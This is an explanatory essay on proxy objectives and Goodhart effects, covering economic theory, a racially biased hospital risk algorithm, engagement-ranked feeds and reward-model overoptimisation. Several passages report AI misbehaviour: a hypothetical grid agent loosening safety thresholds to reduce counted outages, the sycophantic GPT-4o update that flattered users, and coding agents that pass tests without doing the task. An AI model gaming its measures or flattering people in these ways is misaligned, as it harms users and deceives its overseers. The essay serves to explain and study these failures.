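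An example in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), by the philosopher Sven Neth, shows the role of the floor. Someone cares equally about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, and the limit is 2*ˣ* + 2*ʸ* ≤ 20. The best balance is about 3.32 of each, for a utility of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the objective is happiness alone. If beauty cannot fall below zero, optimisation ends with 4.25 of happiness, no beauty and a utility of 4.25. If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would end at 4.32 and utility at about −5.7. Lowering beauty from zero to −10 adds only 0.07 to happiness, but optimisation still favours it because the objective excludes beauty.

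### Paying workers for the measurable part of a job

Economists had studied a similar problem with human workers thirty years earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Milgrom discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder. Opponents thought teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills on the test. They preferred a fixed salary. Standard economic models of the time could not explain why a fixed salary would ever be better when a good measure of output existed.

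Holmström and Milgrom's explanation is that an incentive affects which tasks people attend to as well as how hard they work. They prove it for a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not things like courtesy and attention to detail. The builder is content to work, say, 40 hours a week without a bonus and doesn't mind how that time is divided between the tasks, so the homeowner can pay a fixed sum and ask for a sensible mixture.

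If the homeowner adds a small bonus for punctuality, the builder earns more for an hour spent on speed than for an hour spent on care, so every hour goes into speed. The model assumes that a job done without any care is worthless to the homeowner, so the best bonus is zero. Economists usually explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of financial risk, but this result holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

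Holmström and Milgrom's proof assumes that every hour spent on one task is taken from the other. Their equations also show that rewarding test scores would be more attractive if teaching basic skills made it easier to teach reasoning. They also suggest giving the measurable tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with a steadier wage.

Holmström and Milgrom cite some evidence that fits the theory, from research on electronics companies that sold through their own staff in some districts and through independent representatives in others. The best predictor of a company using its own staff was the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales. They argue that an employer can keep commissions low, which leaves its staff time for work such as maintaining customers' goodwill. The research examined how companies organised their sales, but not whether salespeople neglected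 unmeasured work. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes his wider move from models focused narrowly on performance pay to models of employees with many tasks.

The fixed-wage remedy doesn't work for software. A builder without a bonus still knows what a good kitchen looks like and is willing to make one, but an optimiser needs an objective to choose between actions. Its designers can only limit what it may change or how far it may optimise.

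### When a partial objective helps

Both limits can work. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot has to leave the missing attributes exactly as they were, a suitably chosen partial objective rises only when utility does. In the content-ranking example, holding diversity and well-being at 6 each leaves 28 units for the other two attributes. The system can raise those two attributes to 3.74 each, for a utility of about 19.5, up from 18. But designers usually omit an attribute because they cannot measure it, which also makes it hard to hold constant.

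A partial objective can also help when the starting point is poor. If the four attributes had started at 2, 2, 4 and 4, utility would have risen from 12 to 14.1 even as diversity and well-being fell to zero. In Neth's example with happiness and beauty, optimising happiness alone raises utility from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2, but lowers it from 6 to 4.25 if both start at 3. Theorem 2's condition holds in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine whether a given objective will do harm.

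Neth also thinks that the condition excludes too much, since no utility function with a lower limit can satisfy it, and overoptimisation can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a different test, Actual Balance, which requires that some missing attribute is above its floor today and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. If both hold, optimisation must eventually leave people worse off than when it started. The content-ranking example passes this test when it starts from 18, because with well-being at zero the other three attributes could add up to at most 17.3.

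This seems a more useful question for a designer than whether a set is compact. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. If staff would prefer the department as it is to one whose papers were all worthless, however many it published, then pursuing the count for long enough will make things worse.

Stopping early can also turn a harmful objective into a useful one. The ranking system did well at first because its objective contained the two lowest attributes, and under this resource limit an extra point of a low attribute is cheap. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the gain in utility per unit of resource an attribute's *sensitivity*. They prove that if the objective consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and the robot wastes nothing, then small enough improvements in the objective also improve utility. At 5, 5, 5 and 5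 all the sensitivities are equal and the guarantee runs out. (Before that point, designers can extend the gains by updating the objective as the sensitivities change.)

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a more general result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However tightly we limit the information about people's wishes that an objective can contain, some objective within that limit, optimised to some degree, does better on average than the starting point. The main condition is that the default ways of acting must sometimes differ in how well they turn out. The theorem shows that such an objective exists, but not that any given objective will help if the system stops optimising soon enough.

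They also argue that the danger comes from competence. They imagine an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and whose objective depends partly on the number of outages. If the agent is incompetent, engineers will reject its changes and little will happen. A very capable agent might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. It could loosen the thresholds, which would reduce the number of outages but raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

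To stop optimising at the right moment, somebody has to notice that outcomes are getting worse. Neth points out that this may be hard when the goal includes things nobody can measure, when harm appears late, or when other events also affect outcomes. The people running the ranking system would see revenue and engagement improving throughout.

### Objectives that leave nothing out

Adding the missing attributes to the objective may not solve the problem. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study an AI agent whose objective contains every attribute people care about but trades them off differently than people would. They consider the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that if people dislike some state on this frontier, there is an objective containing all the right attributes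 that leads to it. For example, a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction could still serve as many meals as possible to thoroughly dissatisfied customers.

Whether this matters in practice depends on how wrong the trade-offs are. Suppose the ranking system's objective includes all four attributes but gives ad revenue twice the weight of each of the others. The system settles at about 7.6 for ad revenue and 3.8 for each of the others, and utility is 18.9, still above the initial 18. If ad revenue gets ten times the weight, the system settles at about 9.9 for ad revenue and 1 for each of the others. Utility then drops to 12.8, which is lower than the 14.1 that resulted from leaving out diversity and well-being altogether.

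Cross and colleagues also consider testing an objective by how often it disagrees with people. Two trains approach a junction with two switches, so there are four possible settings. People rate the best setting at 0.9 and two slower ones at 0.7 and 0.4. The fourth causes a crash, which they rate at 0. An agent could agree exactly about the first three but rate the crash at 1. It would pass a test that allowed one disagreement in four, but it would choose the crash because it rates that setting highest.

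An objective is catastrophic if optimising it without limit leads to the state people like least. If the number of possible states is finite and people consider none of them perfect, a test excludes every catastrophic objective only if it allows no disagreement with people's ratings. Twenty on-off switches have over a million settings, so a test that allowed one disagreement in a million would still be too lax. A test can allow more disagreements if people consider several states perfect, because a catastrophic objective then has to be wrong about all of those as well as about a bad one. In a world that varies continuously, even a very strict limit on disagreement is not enough, because an objective can match people's ratings almost everywhere and have a narrow spike at the worst possible point.

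These theorems prove that catastrophic objectives exist, but not how likely training is to produce one, as Cross and colleagues make clear. They also admit that the objective with the spike is "not particularly natural". The results assume an optimiser with unlimited power that can reach any state, whereas a model that selects 200 of 2,000 job applicants can do no worse than pick the worst 200.

Small mistakes can also matter in less contrived cases. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose objective gives a small reward for a step on the way to its goal. Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 100 points but can happen only once every 50 days, an average of 2 points a day. If the objective mistakenly awards 5 points for each day spent at the intermediate step, the agent scores more by staying there forever and never reaching the goal, even though the mistaken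 reward is only a twentieth of the real one.

### People who change their behaviour to suit the measure

In all of these cases, the harm occurs even if nobody knows what the system measures. People who do know can change their behaviour in response. Manheim and Garrabrant call the resulting failures adversarial Goodhart, and distinguish people who already had their own aims from people who gained a new aim because a reward was attached to the measure.

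A possibly untrue story about colonial India shows how rewarding a proxy can make outcomes worse. The British authorities offered money for dead cobras, and some people began breeding cobras to kill. Eventually there were more cobras than before. A dead cobra had been a good sign of a smaller cobra population as long as people could get one only by hunting. Nobody had bred cobras to kill before the reward, so the authorities could not have predicted this from past records.

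Job applicants who learn which answers score well can make a model less accurate in the same way. Suppose the sales firm's model gives points for having volunteered as a fundraiser, because outgoing people tend to enjoy both fundraising and selling. Some shy applicants will then volunteer for an afternoon, others will claim they did, and the answer will no longer distinguish outgoing applicants from the rest.

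Some changes in behaviour are welcome. If the firm requires a driving licence because the job involves driving, an applicant who learns to drive in order to qualify has become a better candidate. Problems arise when people can raise the measure with less effort than it takes to improve what it stands for. Holmström and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who wanted to improve her own performance rating. In 1989 she was caught giving her geography classes the answers to a statewide test of basic skills, which took much less work than teaching those skills.

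Gaming can also make the other problems worse. If only some applicants exaggerate, scores contain more error, and the people at the top of the list are more likely to be there because of that error. In the case where true value and error had equal variance, someone who scored *p* had an expected true value of *p*/2. If exaggeration doubled the variance of the error, the expected true value would fall to *p*/3.

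## What happened when a health algorithm predicted spending instead of illness?

Outsiders can seldom inspect a commercial decision system, so they usually have to guess why it makes mistakes. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had access to a widely used hospital algorithm's input data and scores, the quantity its developer built it to predict, and the patients' later health. This makes theirs the best-documented case of a wrong target in a working system. The algorithm predicted its target accurately, and the harm did not depend on anyone gaming the scores.

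### Choosing patients for extra care

US hospitals and insurers used the algorithm to help choose patients for high-risk care management programmes. These programmes give people with complex health problems extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more primary care appointments, partly to keep them out of the emergency department. They are expensive, so hospitals want to enrol the patients who would benefit most.

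No record contains that benefit, because it is the difference between how a patient fares with the programme and without it, and only one of the two can be observed. Hospitals assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, so the task became predicting need. The developer then measured need by the next year's medical spending. As at CarCorp, the target was the last in a chain of proxies, with spending standing in for need and need for benefit.

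The algorithm made its predictions from the previous year's insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The developer had deliberately left out race.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, all insured. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. For those above the 55th percentile, it gave their doctors background information and asked them to consider the programme.

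### Sicker patients with the same score

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to reach the cut-off.

A count of conditions does not measure how severe they are, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had higher cholesterol and more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Earlier trials and long-term studies imply that gaps of this size correspond to differences in death rates of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for blood sugar.

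The count may understate the gap. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients, 4.31 a year compared with 4.94, so doctors may have missed more of their illnesses.

The cause was that hospitals and insurers spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Among patients with the same specific conditions, the difference was $1,144. In the notation used for the sales firm, recorded spending *Y* was the spending that a patient's illness would normally lead to, *Y\**, plus a gap *T* that averaged $1,801 lower for Black patients than for White patients.

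This was hard to see in the overall averages because Black patients cost more, at $8,442 a year against $7,540 for White patients. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an earlier conference abstract on the research, describes two opposing effects. Black patients had more illness, which raised their costs, but they cost less than White patients with the same illnesses. Spending on Black patients was also lower for surgery and specialists and higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

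Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending on Black patients. Even insured patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children to see a doctor. Some doctors treat Black patients differently, and some Black patients distrust the health system. In one trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. The study does not establish how much each reason contributed, but an algorithm that predicts spending will reproduce the gap whatever its cause.

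Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers, told Chakradhar that the direction of the bias was not obvious beforehand (*Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*, 2019). If the health system serves Black patients badly, they are likely to be sicker, so a tool designed to find sick people should select more of them.

### Why the tool looked unbiased

A common test of a risk score is *calibration* across groups, which asks whether people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. For an outcome *Y* and a score *R*, this means that

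E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White],

where E stands for the average.

The algorithm nearly passes the test when *Y* is spending, because Black and White patients with similar scores cost similar amounts the following year. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm fails when *Y* is the number of chronic conditions, which differed between Black and White patients with similar scores.

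The algorithm could not have passed both tests, because if Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients, then Black patients who cost the same as White patients must be sicker. As at the sales firm, a more accurate model would not have helped.

Counting the people selected would not have revealed the problem, because Black patients looked over-represented. They made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those who scored above the 97th percentile. Excluding race from the inputs didn't help, because the algorithm could still learn from past costs and procedures which patients tended to receive less care.

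Two of the researchers, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, had already warned about related problems in medical data in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017). They point out that health records are imperfect measures of both the outcomes that models predict and the information they use, so models can reproduce and even magnify existing errors. "Moral hazard" is economists' term for taking less care over costs or risks that someone else bears. For example, an insured patient may have a scan of little value because the insurer pays. A model that treats spending as need would count that scan as a sign of need, but miss the need of someone who never saw a doctor.

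The 2017 warning concerned poor measurement, but the hospital algorithm would have been biased even if its spending figures had been perfectly accurate. According to the conference abstract, the bias came from the choice of label rather than from errors in measuring it.

### Three models with different targets

To find out how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. They left out race and changed only the target variable. One model predicted total costs, another predicted "avoidable" costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year.

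The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk:

| Target variable | Share of all total costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

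Each model was best at finding patients who ranked high on its own target, but each also had some success with the other two targets. The researchers call the results notably similar, which slightly overstates the similarity. The patients chosen by the chronic-conditions model accounted for about 40% more of the active conditions than those chosen by the total-cost model, and about a quarter less of the spending. The Black share of the chosen group differed much more, nearly doubling from 14.1% under the total-cost model to 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. A developer could have defended any of the three targets as a measure of who would benefit, yet the choice would have decided who got many of the places.

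### What the figure of 46.5% means

The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers kept the original scores and swapped patients above the cut-off with patients below it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) wrongly presents it as the effect of changing the target from cost to illness.

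The researchers compared White patients above the 97th percentile with Black patients below it. When the Black patient had more chronic conditions, they gave that patient the White patient's place. They continued until the Black and White patients at that cutoff were equally ill.

These exchanges used the number of conditions patients had in the year the algorithm was predicting, which a hospital does not know when it allocates places. The 46.5% therefore shows how unequally the algorithm treated equally ill patients at the cut-off, and a hospital should not expect a new model to achieve it. The model that predicted chronic conditions from the available records reached 26.7%.

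The 17.7% starting point comes from the commercial algorithm, which its developer trained on national data, while the 14.1% starting point comes from the researchers' own cost model, which they trained and tested at one hospital. Comparing 17.7% with 26.7% would therefore mix the effects of the new target and the new training data.

### How much doctors corrected

Doctors could consider anyone above the 55th percentile for enrolment, so the score alone did not decide most enrolments. Because they knew their patients, they might have noticed those the algorithm had scored too low.

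The patients who enrolled made up 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of them were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues compared them with a simulated lottery that enrolled the same proportion of patients at each score level but chose them at random. The lottery group was 18.3% Black, a difference small enough to be chance. The enrolled patients had 3.3% of the sample's active chronic conditions, and the lottery group had 3.4%.

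Doctors could have enrolled more Black patients. If the hospital had chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of the original score, 26.9% of those enrolled would have been Black. If it had ignored that score and chosen the patients with the most predicted conditions overall, the share would have been 29.2%.

Doctors only partly controlled who was enrolled, because eligibility also depended on factors such as which practice patients attended and whether they lived in a nursing home. The comparison therefore measures the whole enrolment process at one hospital, and doctors elsewhere may do better. Still, it gives little support to the idea that a doctor's review will make up for a wrong target.

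### Was cost a mistake or the real aim?

The developer had understandable reasons to predict cost. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the programmes exist partly to reduce spending, and patients with the highest future costs could plausibly benefit most. Cost was also the industry's usual target. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar tools.

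Cost data are also convenient. Ziad Obermeyer, the study's lead author, told Scientific American in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost is an efficient summary of a person's health needs, is available in many datasets and does not require cleaning. And spending is concentrated, with around 5% of the US population accounting for about half of it, according to *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025).

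The hospital had another reason to care about cost. The study covered patients under contracts that pass some of the financial risk of care from insurers to hospitals, so a hospital gains by preventing an expensive admission. If the hospital's goal was to save money, predicted spending was much closer to its intended target, and "label bias" may be the wrong diagnosis.

The researchers described the case in two ways. In their January 2019 conference abstract, they wrote that private organisations were appropriately optimising the variable they focused on, cost, and that the harm arose because society also cares about health. They called this an externality, a harm that falls on people outside a transaction. In the full paper that October, they put more weight on cost as a convenient proxy that developers could replace. *Introducing the Team Card* (2025) returns to the earlier view, presenting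 the choice of target as a choice between reducing costs and increasing access to care.

The label experiment helps to separate these explanations. Even a hospital that cared only about money would have done better to predict avoidable costs than total costs. Care management works mainly by preventing medical crises, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A patient who will need an expensive treatment regardless has a high predicted cost but may offer no savings. The model trained on avoidable costs found 21.5% of the costs that the programme might prevent, against 18.7% for the model trained on total costs. Black patients made up 21.0% of the group it selected, against 14.1%. So part of the bias looks like a mistake by the hospital's own financial standards.

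The rest looks more like a conflict of aims. Predicting chronic conditions instead of avoidable costs would raise the Black share further, to 26.7%, but would find fewer avoidable costs. A hospital interested only in savings would have no reason to switch. This comparison is rough, because not every emergency visit is avoidable and the study did not measure the programme's savings per patient.

### How the vendor and regulators responded

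The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. At the same risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. An analyst interviewed for Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* had asked whether the problem was the tool or how one medical centre used it. The national result shows that the scores were biased well beyond that hospital, although their effect on enrolment would depend on how each hospital used them.

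The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the method unchanged. In a test, this cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The researchers aimed to include the improvement in a future version of the product, and were working on it with the manufacturer without pay.

The study did not name the product, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest US health insurer. UnitedHealth responded that the researchers had confirmed that its cost model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", which was true and undisputed. The company also told Fierce Healthcare that the score was one of many things hospitals should consider, and that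 the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. At the hospital in the study, doctors' knowledge of their patients had changed the outcome very little.

On 25 October 2019, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, asking the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. They called its results unlawful in New York, whether or not the company had intended them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says instead that the algorithm broke no regulator's rule. The letter opened an investigation, so it does not settle the legal question.

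That December, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to two federal agencies and five large health companies to ask what they were doing about biased algorithms (Wyden's office, *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*). New York has since gone further with insurers. In guidance from July 2024, the state told them to test AI systems for unfair discrimination and to look for a less biased alternative if they find a disproportionate effect (Newsday, *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*). That guidance covers decisions about whom to insure and at what price, whereas Impact Pro helped choose patients for extra care.

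### Cost-based targeting since the study

Predicting patients' costs remains an active field, and some uses of it are legitimate. An insurer deciding how much money to set aside, for example, needs a forecast of spending. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) accepts such uses but warns that predicted spending alone may be the wrong basis for choosing who gets additional care. A model that is sound for budgeting can therefore harm patients when a clinic uses it to allocate care.

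Researchers have also used the Obermeyer data to test ways of catching the problem earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) uses a method called AEquity to compare the same three targets on a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. Its results suggest that a hospital could compare possible targets before building a full-sized model.

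A hospital that replaces cost with "need" must still decide how to measure need. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision tools before anyone uses them, shows how much that choice can matter. In one comparison, the agreement of risk scores with need was 0.370 on one measure and 0.724 on another, people's ratings of their own health. The higher figure was partly circular because the model had used those ratings to produce its scores.

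## What happens when AI systems are trained on clicks, approval or test scores?

The hospital algorithm had little effect on the costs it predicted. But developers score social media feeds, chatbots and AI agents on responses to their output, such as clicks, thumbs-ups or passed tests. These systems can therefore raise their scores by changing what they show, write or do, whether or not anyone is better off.

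### How a feed ranks posts

A social media feed has to choose a few posts out of thousands to put at the top. An engagement-based ranking system predicts, for each post, how likely the user is to do things such as click, reply or keep watching. It multiplies each prediction *p* by a weight *w* chosen by the company and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

As of April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and spending at least two minutes on a tweet (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

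Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 2% chance of replying to it. For a political insult, the chances are 5% and 8%. If likes and replies are worth one point each, the photo scores 0.22 and the insult 0.13, so the photo goes first. If a reply is worth ten points instead, the photo scores 0.40 and the insult 0.85, so the insult goes first even though the predictions haven't changed.

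No record shows how many likes a reply should count for in the formula. A company can test which weights keep people on the site longest, but time on the site is another stand-in. The formula also counts a furious reply the same as a delighted one. Like the objective in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content-ranking example, it has no term for users' well-being.

### YouTube's move to watch time

Until 2012 YouTube recommended the videos it expected people to click on. Cristos Goodrow, who worked on the change, gave an example in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Someone looking for footage of a punch would click on a video and find a man in his living room talking about the punch. The viewer would leave and try another video, then another, and the algorithm would count every click as a success.

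On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in recommendations. It explained in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* that the old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, for example with "cleavage thumbnails", even if viewers then abandoned them. When YouTube later extended the change to search, it called the experimental results positive, citing "less clicking, more watching". The new ranking was designed to increase watching, so this result showed that it worked, but not that viewers were happier with what they watched.

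Watch time was probably a better measure than clicks, since people usually get something from a video they finish. But according to Fortune (2019), critics inside and outside YouTube said that it rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. By then YouTube was working on another measure, "quality watch time", but had not decided how it would work.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change its main goal from showing people relevant content to "helping you have more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). The feed would favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers and brands.

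Documents disclosed later add a commercial reason. Metz, writing for CNN Business, described internal charts from late 2017 that showed a decline in users' comments, likes and reshares. That December the company quickly planned a new metric, also called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. It gave points for likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and took account of how the people involved knew each other. The two explanations are compatible, because a company can want both closer friendships and more comments. But because the goal and the metric shared a name, it was easy to forget that nobody had measured whether the interactions meant anything to the people involved.

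Facebook also weighted emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times as heavily as likes. According to Nieman Lab (2021), the company reasoned that a reaction meant the post had made a stronger emotional impression. That may well be true, but infuriating posts can also make a strong impression.

Facebook staff raised concerns about the 2018 ranking change, according to a Wall Street Journal article included in a congressional hearing record (U.S. Congress, 2021). A team of data scientists wrote that the change was having "unhealthy side effects" on some kinds of public posts, including politics and news. Researchers found misinformation and violent content "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts, which the new ranking weighted heavily. Some European political parties told the company that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. Facebook defended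 the change, arguing that partisan divisions had older causes (Fox Business, *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*).

These memos are good evidence that staff saw a problem and told their employer, but weaker evidence of how much the ranking contributed to it, because people may argue just as angrily in an unranked feed.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

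Milli and colleagues tested this by comparing two feeds for each of 806 US Twitter users, whom they recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, and hid them while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order.

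This pre-registered study randomised the order of the tweets but did not randomly assign people to use one feed or the other. It therefore measured which tweets the algorithm picked and how people reacted to each one, not how months of using the feed affect someone.

The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between the algorithm's tweets and the newest tweets. A positive number means the algorithm's tweets scored higher.

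| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets the algorithm selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. They left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

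Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Across all tweets, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement was some guide to what people wanted. But engagement conflicted with stated wishes on politics, where participants said they wanted fewer tweets of the kind the algorithm chose.

The researchers also used those stated wishes as the target, building a feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had been shown. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It removed attacks on the reader's own side but contained about as many attacks on the other side as Twitter's did. What people say they want is therefore also a proxy, and a feed built on it might suit each reader while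 narrowing their view of politics. The test had only 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's algorithm, so a platform that could choose from all tweets might do better.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and few people use Twitter the way the study required, carefully reading ten tweets in a row and filling in a form about each.

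In a separate experiment, Guess and colleagues studied the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram. They measured people's feelings towards political opponents between two weeks and three months after the experiment began, and found no significant effect on polarisation. This is compatible with the Twitter audit, since a tweet can make someone angry for a while without changing their politics. Neither study could detect a change in what people write. If politicians and publishers learn to produce what the algorithm rewards, as the European parties said they had, their posts will also appear in an unranked feed, and comparing the two feeds will miss that part of the harm.

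A platform that shows people more infuriating posts earns advertising revenue from the extra time they spend. This annoys its users and harms anyone affected by a coarser political debate. The platform also loses out if people get fed up and leave. This probably explains why YouTube dealt with misleading thumbnails, which frustrated viewers at once, sooner than with outlandish videos that people went on watching.

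US plaintiffs have tried to hold the companies liable for some of this harm. Dozens of states sued Meta, Facebook's owner, in October 2023, alleging that it had designed its platforms to keep young people using them compulsively. Families and school districts have brought similar claims against Meta and other social media companies. These suits focus on design because a federal law, Section 230, shields platforms from most claims over what their users post.

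### Turning people's ratings into a reward

Chatbot developers had a harder problem than feed designers, because no log records whether an answer was good. The usual solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. From many such choices, developers train a *reward model*, a second AI model that gives any answer a score *r*. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

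P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Equal scores imply that people are equally likely to prefer either answer, and a two-point lead for answer A implies an 88% chance that they prefer A. The developers then have the chatbot write answers and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement, which is itself a proxy for a good answer. In a 2022 paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effects of optimising heavily for such a proxy. Asking people to rate every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, then optimised a language model's answers to score highly on the smaller models.

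The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one that the small model scored highest, the change in the gold score closely followed the formula

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would ordinarily write, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. By this formula the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models trained on more comparisons held up for longer. No real people rated the answers, so the experiment measured the gap between two models, but three years later a widely used chatbot showed that the gap between a reward and people's interests could matter in practice.

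### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of honesty or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

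OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. As in a feed, the result depends on how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. The company thinks the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

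That is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company did not blame the buttons alone. It had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release tracked sycophancy. The user trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that flatters people should do well on these measures, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting one that had learned to win approval.

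Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to trust its numbers over their impressions, which it later described as "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over behaviour such as deception or a bad personality, even when user trials look good.

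People who had asked ChatGPT for personal advice were the most exposed to the flattery, and OpenAI admits that this use was not a primary focus at the time. If the model encouraged someone to act on an angry impulse, that person would bear the consequences, and might have given the answer a thumbs-up. OpenAI lost some reputation and a few days' work. It acted quickly, partly because so many users could see the problem and compare their experiences, which would have been harder if the model had flattered only a few of them.

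### Agents that pass the test without doing the task

For tasks such as writing software, developers can replace human approval with an automatic check. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps, gets a reward if its code passes the tests. This removes the incentive to flatter, but the agent may still find a way to pass the tests without completing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

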